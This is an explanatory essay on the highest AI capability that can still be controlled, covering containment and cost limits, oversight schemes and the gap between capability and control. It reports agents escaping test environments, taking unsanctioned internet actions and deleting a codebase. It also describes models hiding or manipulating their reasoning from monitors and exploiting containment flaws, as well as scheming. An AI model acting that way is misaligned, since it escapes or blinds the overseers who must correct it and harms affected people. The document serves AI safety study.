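# The Highest AI Capability That Can Be Controlled: Definition, Two Ways to Exceed It, and Measurement

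## Capability, control and why anyone would look for a limit

In AI safety, the maximum controllable capability is the highest level of ability at which people can use an AI system while keeping the risk of serious harm acceptably low. Above that level, either no available safeguards can keep the risk that low, or sufficient safeguards cost more than the system's work is worth. The question has become pressing with AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent's mistake or sabotage can take effect before anyone has reviewed it.

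The highest AI capability that can be controlled depends on both the system and the safeguards around it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review commissioned by some 30 nations and international organisations, points out that better safeguards raise the minimum capability a system would need to undermine human control. A developer who improves the safeguards therefore raises the limit.

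### Capability and aims

A system's capability level is how much it can do at its best. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions. By this definition, a model that fails a task with a clumsy prompt but succeeds with a better one had the capability all along, and a tester who stopped at the first prompt would have underestimated the model.

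Some researchers express capability as a single score, others as a profile of separate abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a profile of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and treats systems that are high in all three as the hardest to control. A chess engine, which is very capable but only at chess, raises no such concern. Autonomy differs from the other two because it is partly a matter of permission, so a company can take it away from a model without making the model less able. A weakness of profiles is that thresholds for single abilities usually leave out the risk that two moderate abilities are dangerous together, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* points out.

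A system's aims are the outcomes its behaviour steers towards, including in situations nobody tested. Saying that a system has aims does not imply that it is conscious. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the same caveat about "scheming", the field's term for a system covertly working against the people in charge of it.

An AI's capability can vary independently of its aims, and *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) analyses the two separately. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use for nuclear plants, to trace an accident back to the conditions that must all hold for it to happen. The accident here is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. It happens only if the system gains a decisive advantage over humanity and also acts unsafely.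 The advantage requires that such a system is possible, that somebody builds its forerunner, and that containment fails. The unsafe action requires that the designers fail to give the system safe goals, that it does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and that nothing deters it. If any of these six conditions is absent, the catastrophe does not occur. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought the values too uncertain, so the tree does not show how likely the catastrophe is. It does show why work on a system's aims (usually called alignment) and work on limiting what the system can do are different jobs, either of which could be enough if it succeeded completely.

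A developer who was sure of a system's aims would have little need for the second job. That certainty is hard to reach because testers mostly see behaviour, and a system with good aims may leave the same test record as one that behaves well only because it is being tested. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the American non-profit the Institute for Security and Technology, lists this possibility as a warning sign, along with models that conceal their reasoning from researchers' inspection tools and models whose goals served well in training but fail in new contexts. In a November 2026 proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI forecast "further degradation" in the dominant methods of auditing alignment, and models that more often recognise when they are being tested.

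So the developer assumes the AI's aims are bad and asks whether the controls would still prevent serious harm. Banks do something similar when they require two signatures on a large payment without suspecting either clerk. This assumption also gives some protection against ordinary mistakes, where a barrier is useful even if the AI's aims are fine. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models acted on real computer systems during what was supposed to be a training exercise. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Anthropic explained that Claude had followed its general instructions and treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

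For a while, a developer can avoid the problem of control by showing that a model is too weak to do the harm. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* gives the example of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. METR based its case on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max mainly on the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes, which METR considered far too short for it to conduct AI research by itself or survive outside the company's control. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours, four and a half times as long. Once models are too capable for this argument, developers have to argue instead that their safeguards would stop a model that is able to do harm. The maximum controllable capability is the point at which that argument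 also stops holding.

### Control, containment and oversight

Suppose a company has a coding agent that maintains its software. The agent reads the code, writes changes, runs tests, and works through a list of reported bugs overnight. Safeguards are everything the company does to prevent the agent from causing harm in use. Some safeguards are containment, which limits what the agent can reach and affect. For example, the agent works on a copy of the code, has no password to the customer database, and cannot release anything to customers. Others are oversight, which means observing and judging what the agent does, such as by having a program record every command and an engineer read each change before release. The company wants these safeguards to give it control, which means the risk of unacceptable harm stays within what the company is willing to tolerate, even if the agent's aims are bad.

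Control can fail even when containment works. The agent might stay inside its enclosure but write a change with a serious flaw, and if the engineer approves it, the company ships the flaw to its customers. Something similar happened in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, stresses that no agent had to escape the test environment, which worked as its builders intended. The agents could do more than anyone had meant to authorise.

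Containment did fail in other cases that year. Over the summer, agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems, and the laboratories quickly tightened security. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology in December, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with capability, and that people can neither contain nor control what they cannot see. Bhushan's point was that sound containment is not enough. Verma adds that containment itself depends on oversight, since a company that cannot detect a breach has no grounds for believing there was none. Security specialists at the Black Hat conference in August had raised the same problem. They told Axios (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026) that agents leaving their test environments was nothing new, but that it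 was surprising how few internal controls the laboratories had for noticing it in real time. The specialists work on defending against agents, so they had some interest in finding the defences poor, but the laboratories' hurried tightening afterwards suggests they were not far wrong.

Oversight without containment has the opposite problem, because the company learns exactly what went wrong but too late to prevent it. The *Singapore Consensus* describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025, and even a complete record of the deletion would not have restored the code.

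The literature does not use "control" and "oversight" consistently. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how management scholars, regulators and AI researchers use the two terms and found them often conflated, even in texts that make human oversight a legal requirement. They propose distinguishing them mainly by time and purpose. In their scheme, control operates before or during a system's work and prevents failures. Oversight happens afterwards or at the policy level, and it detects failures, remedies them or creates incentives to avoid the next one. They call the two together "supervision". Dividing measures by function (limiting or observing) groups them differently from dividing them by time, as the coding agent shows.

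| Safeguard on the coding agent | By function | In the scheme of Manheim and Homewood |
|---|---|---|
| Works on a copy of the code, with no access to customer data | Containment | Control, technical, before use |
| Engineer must approve each change | Oversight | Control, human, during use |
| Alarm on unusual commands, with a person on call | Oversight | Oversight, preventive and passive |
| Specialists attack the set-up before launch | Oversight | Oversight, preventive and active |
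| Managers review the logs each month | Oversight | Oversight, after the fact |

The alarm shows how much the functions depend on one another. Manheim and Homewood observe that oversight can prevent a failure only if there is also some means of control. An alarm prevents nothing if the person it reaches cannot halt the agent.

Manheim and Homewood argue that control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge on the spot. Engineers can define limits for a fuel injector because they know the whole system and every state it can be in. No one can write down every acceptable change to a large program, so the company falls back on the engineer's judgement. Tests can check code changes, and formal proofs can sometimes guarantee their properties, but Manheim and Homewood do not consider real-time oversight of changes to complex systems meaningful, because even the people actively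 developing such a system often do not understand what a change will do. That seems too strong for a ten-line repair, which a competent reviewer can usually follow. But it is hard to dispute for an agent that rewrites thousands of lines overnight, and the engineer's approval can become the box-ticking that Manheim and Homewood warn about elsewhere in the paper.

Manheim and Homewood also suggest a rough measure of supervision: multiply the share of the system's work that reviewers cover, the share of failures they detect and the share of those they correct. With invented figures of 90, 80 and 90 per cent, reviewers would deal with about 65 per cent of harmful changes and miss more than a third. This calculation assumes that harm is spread evenly across the work. An agent with bad aims might concentrate harm where review is weakest, so the estimate is optimistic for the case developers are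 supposed to plan for. Manheim and Homewood conclude that meaningful supervision may not be possible for some systems, and that whoever deploys a system should have to argue that its supervision is sufficient for the particular risk.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as relative to who holds it and at what level, so that people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence. For example, an engineer may lose track of what a coding agent has done to one program while the company can still shut the agent off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) reserves "loss of control" for more serious cases, in which a model departs so far from its authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the outcome. The limit on capability concerns loss of control in this second sense.

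All these safeguards make the agent less useful. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes the trade-off Microsoft faced with an agent that does engineering work on its cloud service. Human review made the agent safer but limited its autonomy, while permanent credentials preserved its autonomy but increased the risk. Microsoft moved the restrictions out of the model and into the software environment where it runs. Jaloza presents this as a safer middle course, relying on Microsoft's account of its own product.

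### Why the strongest controllable system

The company could improve safety by using a weaker agent, and often it should. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that users commonly ask AI systems to answer simple questions or summarise texts, which takes far less than state-of-the-art intelligence. It recommends matching a system's intelligence to the difficulty and danger of the job. But some jobs, including research on making AI safe, need the strongest system available.

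The limit matters strategically because it affects when a company should pause. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* summarises a plan that accompanies *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for how governments and companies should handle the approach of superintelligence. The plan is for a responsible company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months and can use that lead to pause. If the company pauses later, its systems will be stronger and get more safety research done in each month of the pause, but if it pauses too late, nobody will be able to control them. The plan's default is to stop when systems become capable enough, in principle, to take over AI research and safety work entirely. The source document for the plan is marked as a very rough draft.

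Whether that default is sound depends on where the limit lies. If people can still control systems capable enough to take over safety research, they can have those systems do much of the research under control and decide afterwards how far to trust them. If control fails at a lower capability, the company must either stop at systems that can help less or go on despite what is, according to the summary, probably a substantial risk of AI takeover. Under the plan, the company accepts some of that risk at the earlier stages to have more time later. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* starts from the premise that control becomes infeasible once systems are capable enough, and recommends handing the work to systems only slightly more capable than it requires.

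*On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* argues that even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment research, it still matters how long they have to do it. The roadmap predicts that, past a certain point, more capable systems will not produce more usable research, because human understanding will be the bottleneck. People would have to hold a smarter system back until they had checked its results.

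*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the relationship in a formula. The capability–control gap at time *t* is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where the first quantity stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems and the second for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever the first grows faster than the second. It would be convenient to place the limit where G is zero, but the formula is schematic, and no one has a common unit in which to subtract one quantity from the other. A widening gap does not by itself establish that control has become inadequate, as the paper also acknowledges.

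### From confinement to caps

Proposals to control powerful AI long predate the agents that now need controlling. In 1965, I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" whose benefits depended on people keeping it under control. Early designs relied on confinement, meaning restrictions built into the system itself. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI" that could only answer questions, and in 2013 Yampolskiy and Fox considered how to test an AI while it had no connection to the world. Barrett and Baum's 2016 classification of such measures counted limits on an AI's self-improvement as a form of containment, so the idea of capping capability appeared early. It stayed abstract while systems were weak, and in January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* still stated that no existing AI was capable of undermining human control. In July 2026, *AI 2040* by Kokotajlo,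 Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommended delaying superintelligence until 2040, and the accompanying roadmap named the limit "Maximum Controllable AI". By the autumn, the debate had turned to caps that developers might adopt. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) builds on a proposed upper bound for capability and autonomy, and Pachocki called for common limits across the industry. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) opposes such caps, arguing that the danger lies in what an AI controls and knows rather than in how intelligent it is.

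## What "maximum controllable capability" means

The roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* calls the limit "Max-C AI". According to the *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap*, the roadmap defines it as the highest level of capability "at which control techniques remain effective". This definition covers both ways of exceeding the limit, but it doesn't specify how reliable the containment must be, how much work the system must do, or how much of a burden control can impose before it is too much.

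The plan's default pause point, which the roadmap calls "Min-H", depends only on a model's abilities. Max-C also depends on the safeguards, so the same model can be below Max-C at one company and above it at another. An exact definition of Max-C therefore has to describe the safeguards as well as the model.

### From "controllable" to two limits

Suppose for now that a single score *c* measures a system's capability. A company uses the system in a deployment setting *d*, which covers its tasks, permissions, tools and number of copies. The company chooses a set of safeguards *s* from the collection *S* of all the sets available to it. The residual risk R(c, s, d) is the chance of unacceptable harm, over a year of use for example, that remains with those safeguards in place. The risk tolerance T is the highest residual risk that the people deciding will accept. Capability level *c* is controllable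 in setting *d* if

R(c, s, d) ≤ T for at least one s in S.

In words, some available set of safeguards keeps the risk within tolerance.

R is the risk assuming the system's aims are bad. A more capable system with bad aims could do anything a weaker one could, so its worst-case risk under the same safeguards is at least as high. So if one capability level is controllable, every lower level is too, and it makes sense to speak of a limit. This reasoning doesn't apply to accidents, because a more skilled system may cause fewer of them.

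As it stands, the definition has a hole. Switching a system off is a safeguard, and a superintelligence that is switched off does no harm, so every capability level would count as controllable. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI safety requires controllability, closes the hole by adding a condition. It defines a controllable system as one whose behaviour people can reliably constrain, interrupt, override or redirect while it runs, "while preserving normal functionality when no such control is active". A system that is permanently off fails this test. But a system that its operators have to interrupt every few seconds would pass, because it functions normally in between. It is safer to look at the work a system does with its safeguards on. Let V(c, s, d) be the value of the work that people accept from the system under safeguards *s*. The containment limit is then

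C_contain = the highest c such that, for some s in S, R(c, s, d) ≤ T and V(c, s, d) > 0.

In words, it is the highest capability level at which some available safeguards keep the risk within tolerance while the system still does work.

Requiring only that a system "still does work" is a low bar, so the definition needs a setting that specifies the tasks. A superintelligence allowed to give one yes-or-no answer a year does some work, and people might well be able to contain it. But it would not count towards the containment limit for maintaining software, which is the highest capability level at which a system can maintain software within the risk tolerance.

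The formula does not guarantee that a highest level exists. One does exist if, as Redwood Research assumes, control becomes infeasible once systems are capable enough. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is more pessimistic and finds a strong case that complete control is impossible. It describes control as falling as capability and autonomy rise, and suggests looking for an equilibrium where people trade some capability for some control. The containment limit is a more exact version of that equilibrium. Because people can set T above zero, the limit does not require complete control, so the impossibility of complete control would not show that the limit is low.

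A company also wants its system to be worth the trouble. Let K(c, s, d) be the control overhead, meaning everything the safeguards cost in computing power, delay, human time and work the system is not allowed to do. Net useful work is N = V − K. (Forbidden work can count either as a smaller V or as a larger K, but counting it as both would charge for it twice.) Let A be the net useful work the company would get from its best alternative, which may be a weaker system or no AI system at all. The cost limit is

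C_cost is the highest c such that, for some s in S, R(c, s, d) ≤ T, V(c, s, d) > 0 and N(c, s, d) > A.

The cost limit is the highest capability level at which safeguards keep the risk within tolerance and still leave more net useful work than the best alternative. Any level that meets these conditions also meets those for the containment limit, so the cost limit can never exceed the containment limit.

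Some invented figures illustrate how large a difference the choice of alternative makes. The safeguards at each level are the ones that leave the most net useful work while keeping the risk within tolerance.

| Capability level | Value of accepted work | Control overhead | Net useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 34 | 12 | 22 |
| 4 | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| 5 | 68 | 75 | −7 |
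| 6 | No available safeguards are sufficient | – | – |

The containment limit is 5. If the company's only alternative is to do without AI, the cost limit is 4, because a level-4 system still leaves the company better off and a level-5 system does not. If the company could use a level-3 system instead, it would gain 22 rather than 16, so its cost limit is 3. In general, if a company can choose freely among weaker systems, the cost limit is the level at which net useful work peaks. The roadmap describes overhead becoming "prohibitively expensive", which is closer to the break-even reading, which gives 4, than to the best-return reading, which gives 3.

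### What the limit depends on

The limit can change for the same model, because people can disagree about the risk tolerance and can change the safeguards, the alternative or the deployment setting.

Anyone setting a risk tolerance must first decide which harms are unacceptable. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. It sorts events by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" is easy to stop and does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. By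 this scheme, a coding system that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions caused only a deviation. For a company that tolerates almost no deviations, agents as unreliable as that one are already above the limit. The limit is higher if the company counts only bounded and strict loss of control as unacceptable.

The more steeply risk rises with capability, the less people's disagreements about tolerable risk affect where they put the containment limit. Suppose the residual risk under the best available safeguards doubles with each capability level. Someone who tolerates ten times as much risk as a colleague will then put the limit about 3.3 levels higher, because doubling 3.3 times is roughly a tenfold increase. If the risk instead rises a hundredfold with each level, their limits will be only half a level apart.

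The available safeguards depend partly on how a developer releases a model. With an open-weight release, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer can neither monitor it nor shut it down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a cap on capability is then the only remaining safety measure. In the notation used here, "no safeguards" is the only option in S that the developer can count on, and the containment limit falls to just below the danger threshold, the level at which an unprotected system could cause severe harm. *MAIAM* therefore combines a "Capability Boundary", the most capability and autonomy that anyone should build or deploy, with an "Accessibility Boundary", which narrows who may use a system, and on what terms, as its capability rises. Without the second boundary, everyone would have access to every capability below the first, including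 those that some people could use dangerously.

The alternative affects only the cost limit, at least directly. If a competitor is about to build a less safe system, a company may feel it has to continue, but its own system is no easier to contain. The pressure may change the company's tolerance, T, however. Redwood Research argues that outside pressure can justify a good deal of risk, and that with very little time left it could even make sense to hand over to AIs that are probably scheming. A company that reasons this way will raise T, and its stated containment limit will rise even though none of its safeguards has improved. Anyone comparing two companies' limits should therefore check that both used the same tolerance.

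The deployment setting can matter more than any of these. An armed force, for example, could use the same model to transcribe archival documents or as part of a targeting system. Stix and colleagues use this contrast to show that two uses in the same organisation can carry very different risks. They note that a malfunction in the targeting system is likely to do more damage, though it is not necessarily more likely to happen, and that people often have little time to respond in such high-stakes uses.

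Suppose, using invented numbers, that the safeguards in both uses leave a 1 in 100 chance each year that a serious fault gets through. In the archive, 1 in 10,000 such faults leads to unacceptable harm, perhaps because an official relies on a falsified document, so the residual risk is 1 in a million a year. In the targeting system, half of such faults lead to unacceptable harm, so the residual risk is 1 in 200 a year. If the force tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, these safeguards are enough to control the model in the archive but not in the targeting system.

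The force could add a safeguard by comparing every recommended target with independent intelligence. To cut the risk from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000, this check would have to stop 98 per cent of the faults that now get through. If a check that thorough takes a day and the targets move within an hour, the recommendations will be out of date before the force can use them. Unless a faster check exists, the same model is above the containment limit for targeting and well below it for the archive. Stix and colleagues think people should reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards, so no level of capability counts as controllable for those uses.

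If a company finds its system above the limit and doesn't want to switch to a weaker one, it can therefore either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the system to what the current safeguards can cover. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives both options using methods from safety engineering. When a model's capability or autonomy exceeds what the safeguards were built for, the organisation has to notice the mismatch and then take one of these steps. Similarly, when a system works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene, they have to slow it down or hold back its outputs until they have caught up. Upgrading the safeguards raises the limit for the same use, while restricting the model moves it to a narrower use with a higher limit. Both options add costs, which are reflected in the cost limit.

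### Hard cases for a single score

Some systems are weak overall but superhuman in one skill. That skill may be harmless, like playing chess. The *Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver but poses a negligible risk of loss of control. An equally narrow system that was superhuman at finding flaws in software would pose a greater risk, because software runs almost everything, including the safeguards.

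The definition of maximum controllable capability has to use a system's score on each ability, because two systems with the same average can differ in whether they can be controlled. Suppose testers rate two abilities, planning and finding software flaws, from 0 to 10. A system that scores 8 and 4 has an average of 6, and so does a system that scores 3 and 9. A company may be able to control the first system but not the second, so an average of 6 doesn't determine whether a system is controllable.

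If each system is described by a profile of abilities, the controllable systems form a region. A company that can control a system with a certain profile can also control any system that is weaker in every ability, by the same argument from bad aims as before. The region therefore has an outer edge, but no single highest point. Profiles of (8, 4) and (5, 6) may both lie on the edge, and neither is higher than the other. If a regulator capped each ability separately, the permitted region would be a rectangle. But if the abilities are dangerous in combination, the controllable region excludes the rectangle's upper corner, where a system is just under both caps. A developer can also bring a model back inside the edge by weakening only one ability. For example, the *Singapore Consensus* mentions techniques that make text models less knowledgeable about biological hazards.

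Many copies of a modest system raise a different problem. Copying a model does not make any one copy more capable, so the number of copies belongs to the deployment setting. It can still push the system over the limit. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing unacceptable harm, independently of the others. With *n* copies, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n,

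which for 10,000 copies is about 9.5 per cent. A company that tolerated a risk of 1 in 10,000 could run ten copies but not ten thousand.

Copies of one model, however, are unlikely to fail independently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that systems sharing a model, data or infrastructure may share the same weaknesses. If ten thousand copies fail together or not at all, the chance of a failure stays at 1 in 100,000, but each failure is ten thousand times as large, and a harm that was tolerable from one copy may be unacceptable from all of them. Bad aims make correlated failure more likely, because the copies would have the same aims. The same paper calls the number of copies an inadequate measure of effective capability, since copies also need computing power, permissions and local information, and may coordinate badly. An evaluator could instead score the capability of the whole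 fleet as one system, provided the number of copies is not also counted as part of the setting.

### A point, a region or a moving line

If someone invents a better safeguard a year after a company releases a model, the company has more options, so the limit either rises or stays the same. A model that was above the limit may now be below it, even though the model hasn't changed. This does not make the original release acceptable, because the company ran a risk above its own tolerance for a year. The new safeguard counts as available only if the company can apply it to the model in question. The company can add a monitor to a model on its own servers, but not to copies that other people have downloaded.

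If researchers discover that a monitor has always missed a certain kind of harm, the real limit was always lower than the company thought, and only the estimate has changed. The model's capability can also rise after release if it gets better tools, memory or surrounding software.

Whether the limit is a point, a region or a moving line depends on what people hold fixed. It is a point for a single score, with one setting, one tolerance and the safeguards available on one day. For several abilities, it is the edge of a region. Both the point and the edge move over time, so a claim about the limit needs a date as well as a number. Pachocki's proposal for common limits allows for this movement. According to Kaplan's summary in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour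 had reached a particular milestone, and would then move on to the next limit.

The limit on controllable capability can change over time, which causes trouble if the systems change faster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the term "control lag" for when consequential changes to deployed systems come faster than people can assess and respond to them. Control lag doesn't have to end in failure, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, or the company may postpone deployment until it has caught up.

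In practice, the limit is uncertain even on a given day. If a company's best estimates put the residual risk of a level-5 system anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and its tolerance is 1 in 10,000, it cannot tell which side of the limit the system is on. A cautious company would go by the higher estimate and stop earlier. People can also disagree about how bad to assume the system's aims are. Redwood Research describes control as a matter of degree, with a weak version that gives a small amount of assurance against some kinds of misalignment short of the worst case. Someone satisfied with the weak version would find a higher limit for the same model and safeguards, so the assumption about aims has to be stated along with the tolerance.

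### The capability–control gap

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines the gap between capability and control as G = C_AI − C_control, but the two quantities have no common unit. Suppose, with invented scores, that over a year AI capability rises from 40 to 60 on one index while control capacity rises from 50 to 65 on another. G rises by 5, so control seems to be falling behind. If the control index had awarded twice as many points for everything, control capacity would have risen from 100 to 130 and G would have fallen by 10. Control would then seem to be catching up, even though only the scoring had changed.

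Converting both indices to a scale from 0 to 1 would not solve this. The paper notes that sharing a range does not make two unrelated indices comparable, and that the choice of scales and weights would affect both the size of the gap and how fast it seems to grow. It recommends separate requirements for separate kinds of failure, because improvements elsewhere can hide a weak barrier in a total score. For the coding agent, an even stricter limit on network access would raise a total score for control, but it would not stop an engineer from approving flawed code without understanding it.

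The paper introduces a hypothetical critical value of the gap, G_crit, at or above which a particular set of controls would be inadequate for a specified kind of behaviour. The gap may therefore be too wide even while it is shrinking. The paper gives no number for G_crit and warns that the gap provides neither a universal safety threshold nor a probability of catastrophe.

One way to give the gap a unit is to let C_control be the containment limit for a stated setting and tolerance, measured in the same units as capability. G is then the system's capability minus the limit, and control is inadequate whenever G is positive. A system at level 7 with a containment limit of 5 has a gap of 2. The subtraction now makes sense, but it can't help anyone find the limit, because they need to know the limit to calculate the gap. At best, a company could use the gap to track how close its systems are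 to a limit it has estimated another way. It would also need a separate gap for each setting, since the armed force's single model would have a negative gap in the archive and a positive one in the targeting system.

### Is capability the right thing to limit?

Stix and colleagues doubt that policymakers can start from capability. They compared the capabilities and tendencies listed in the *International AI Safety Report* with those in the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. Both lists included deception, autonomous replication and AI research, but the report added others, such as persuasion and offensive hacking, and the code included several behaviours, such as seeking power. Researchers also disagree about what each capability consists of. For example, some think a system would have to be able to copy itself before autonomous replication could lead to loss of control, and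 others do not. Stix and colleagues argue that settling these disagreements would not be enough, because nobody knows the level at which a given capability becomes dangerous or how several capabilities add up.

They recommend acting on three things outside the model: its deployment context, its "affordances" and its permissions. Deployment context means the model's use and surroundings, as in the contrast between the archive and the targeting system. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and permissions are the actions it is authorised to take. For example, a system may be able to reach a social media site and read its posts but have no permission to publish. If it had permission but could not reach the site, it could not publish either. Decision-makers can restrict all three today, without first settling which capabilities matter.

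The objection is strong against any single number that is supposed to be safe everywhere. It is weaker against a limit that already includes the setting and the safeguards, because *d* and *s* cover most of what Stix and colleagues want to restrict. It still has some force, because anyone locating the edge of the controllable region has to know which abilities to put in the profile, and the disagreements Stix and colleagues describe remain on that question.

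Stix and colleagues' own approach also runs into a limit on capability. They expect pressure to relax the restrictions, because the restrictions make systems less useful. They also think that a much more advanced system might persuade people to give it more access, or get around the restrictions in ways nobody can foresee. They use the term "state of vulnerability" for the point at which a system either has enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong, or could obtain that access by itself. This last possibility is also a problem for the definition, because R(c, s, d) assumes that people choose the setting. Once a system can widen its own access, the setting depends partly on the system, and a risk estimate for the setting people chose may no longer apply to the one the system is working in.

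## When capability outruns containment

A company's safeguards can become insufficient even if the company doesn't change them. The system may become better at security than the people who built the environment it runs in. Its work may become too hard for overseers to judge, or it may work too fast or in too many copies for anyone to follow. Each of these raises the residual risk, and if no other available safeguards can bring that risk back within tolerance, the system is above the containment limit.

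### Better at security than its builders

Containment is mostly software, such as the permissions that keep a coding agent out of a customer database. Software has flaws, and its builders fix the ones they find. An agent with bad aims needs to find only one they missed, so the strength of the containment depends on how skilled the builders are compared with the agent.

Suppose the surroundings start out with 20 serious flaws. The builders miss each flaw with a probability of 5 per cent, and the agent finds each missed flaw with a probability of 1 per cent. The chance that the agent finds at least one is then

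1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.01)^20,

or about 1 per cent. If a stronger agent finds half of the missed flaws, the chance is about 40 per cent, although the surroundings are the same. To bring it back to 1 per cent, the builders would have to miss one flaw in 1,000 instead of one in 20. An agent that is 50 times better at finding flaws therefore requires builders who miss 50 times fewer.

The builders can also give the agent less to attack. If they connect it to fewer programs, so that its surroundings start with 2 flaws instead of 20, the stronger agent's chance falls from 40 per cent to about 5 per cent. But they can't remove every connection, because the agent needs some to do its job.

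Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, says models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and expects that agents will be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure. If that is right, people who rely on their own skill to build containment will fall behind the models.

### Work that overseers cannot judge

An agent can also stay inside its enclosure and hand over harmful work that its overseers approve. The overseers have to get better at checking as the work gets harder, though they don't have to be able to do it themselves. A computer program can check a fully detailed mathematical proof line by line, so a mathematician can rely on a proof too long for anyone to read. But this requires an exact statement of what counts as correct, and nobody can write one for a redesign of a company's software or a plan for a research project. Without such a check,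 overseers have to rely on judgement, and researchers have found that oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap between a system and its overseers grows.

If overseers cannot judge a piece of work, they may still be able to judge how the system arrived at it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning in training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it.

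In *An Alien Mind*, however, Pachocki says OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning is "progressively diminishing". One cause is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise many of those messages in training. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and becoming much more capable without writing any down. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI says it did not intend.

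Pachocki also considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can have better aims and still be harder to control, because control has to work even if people have misjudged those aims. Pachocki does not think the monitoring problem is insurmountable, and hopes to train monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity. If those monitors worked, overseers would depend less on what a model writes down.

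### Too fast or too many to follow

Sometimes people could judge any single piece of work, but there is too much for them to review it all. Anthropic had this problem when it searched its records for tests in which its models had reached the internet. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. A person spending one minute on each and working 1,700 hours a year would need about 90 years to finish, so Anthropic had Claude review them instead.

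For safeguards to keep pace with an AI system, reviewers have to cover more as it produces more and react sooner as it gets faster. If an agent works ten times as fast, an engineer has a tenth of the time to stop it. People don't read or react much faster than they used to, so the improvement has to come from hiring more reviewers, automating the review, or setting automatic limits, such as a cap on how many files an agent can delete in an hour.

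A company can usually slow a system down or run fewer copies, though doing so can greatly reduce the work it gets from the system. Speed and numbers alone therefore seldom put a system above the containment limit. The exceptions are jobs in which a slow system is useless, such as choosing targets that move within an hour.

### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a measurement of how good models have become at security work. The models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated network, or cyber range. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with a security company, SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls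 it the institute's hardest range to date and explains that its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. The testers gave the models a goal, in effect to take administrative control of the research part of the network, but no guidance on how to reach it.

| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
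| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 completed runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

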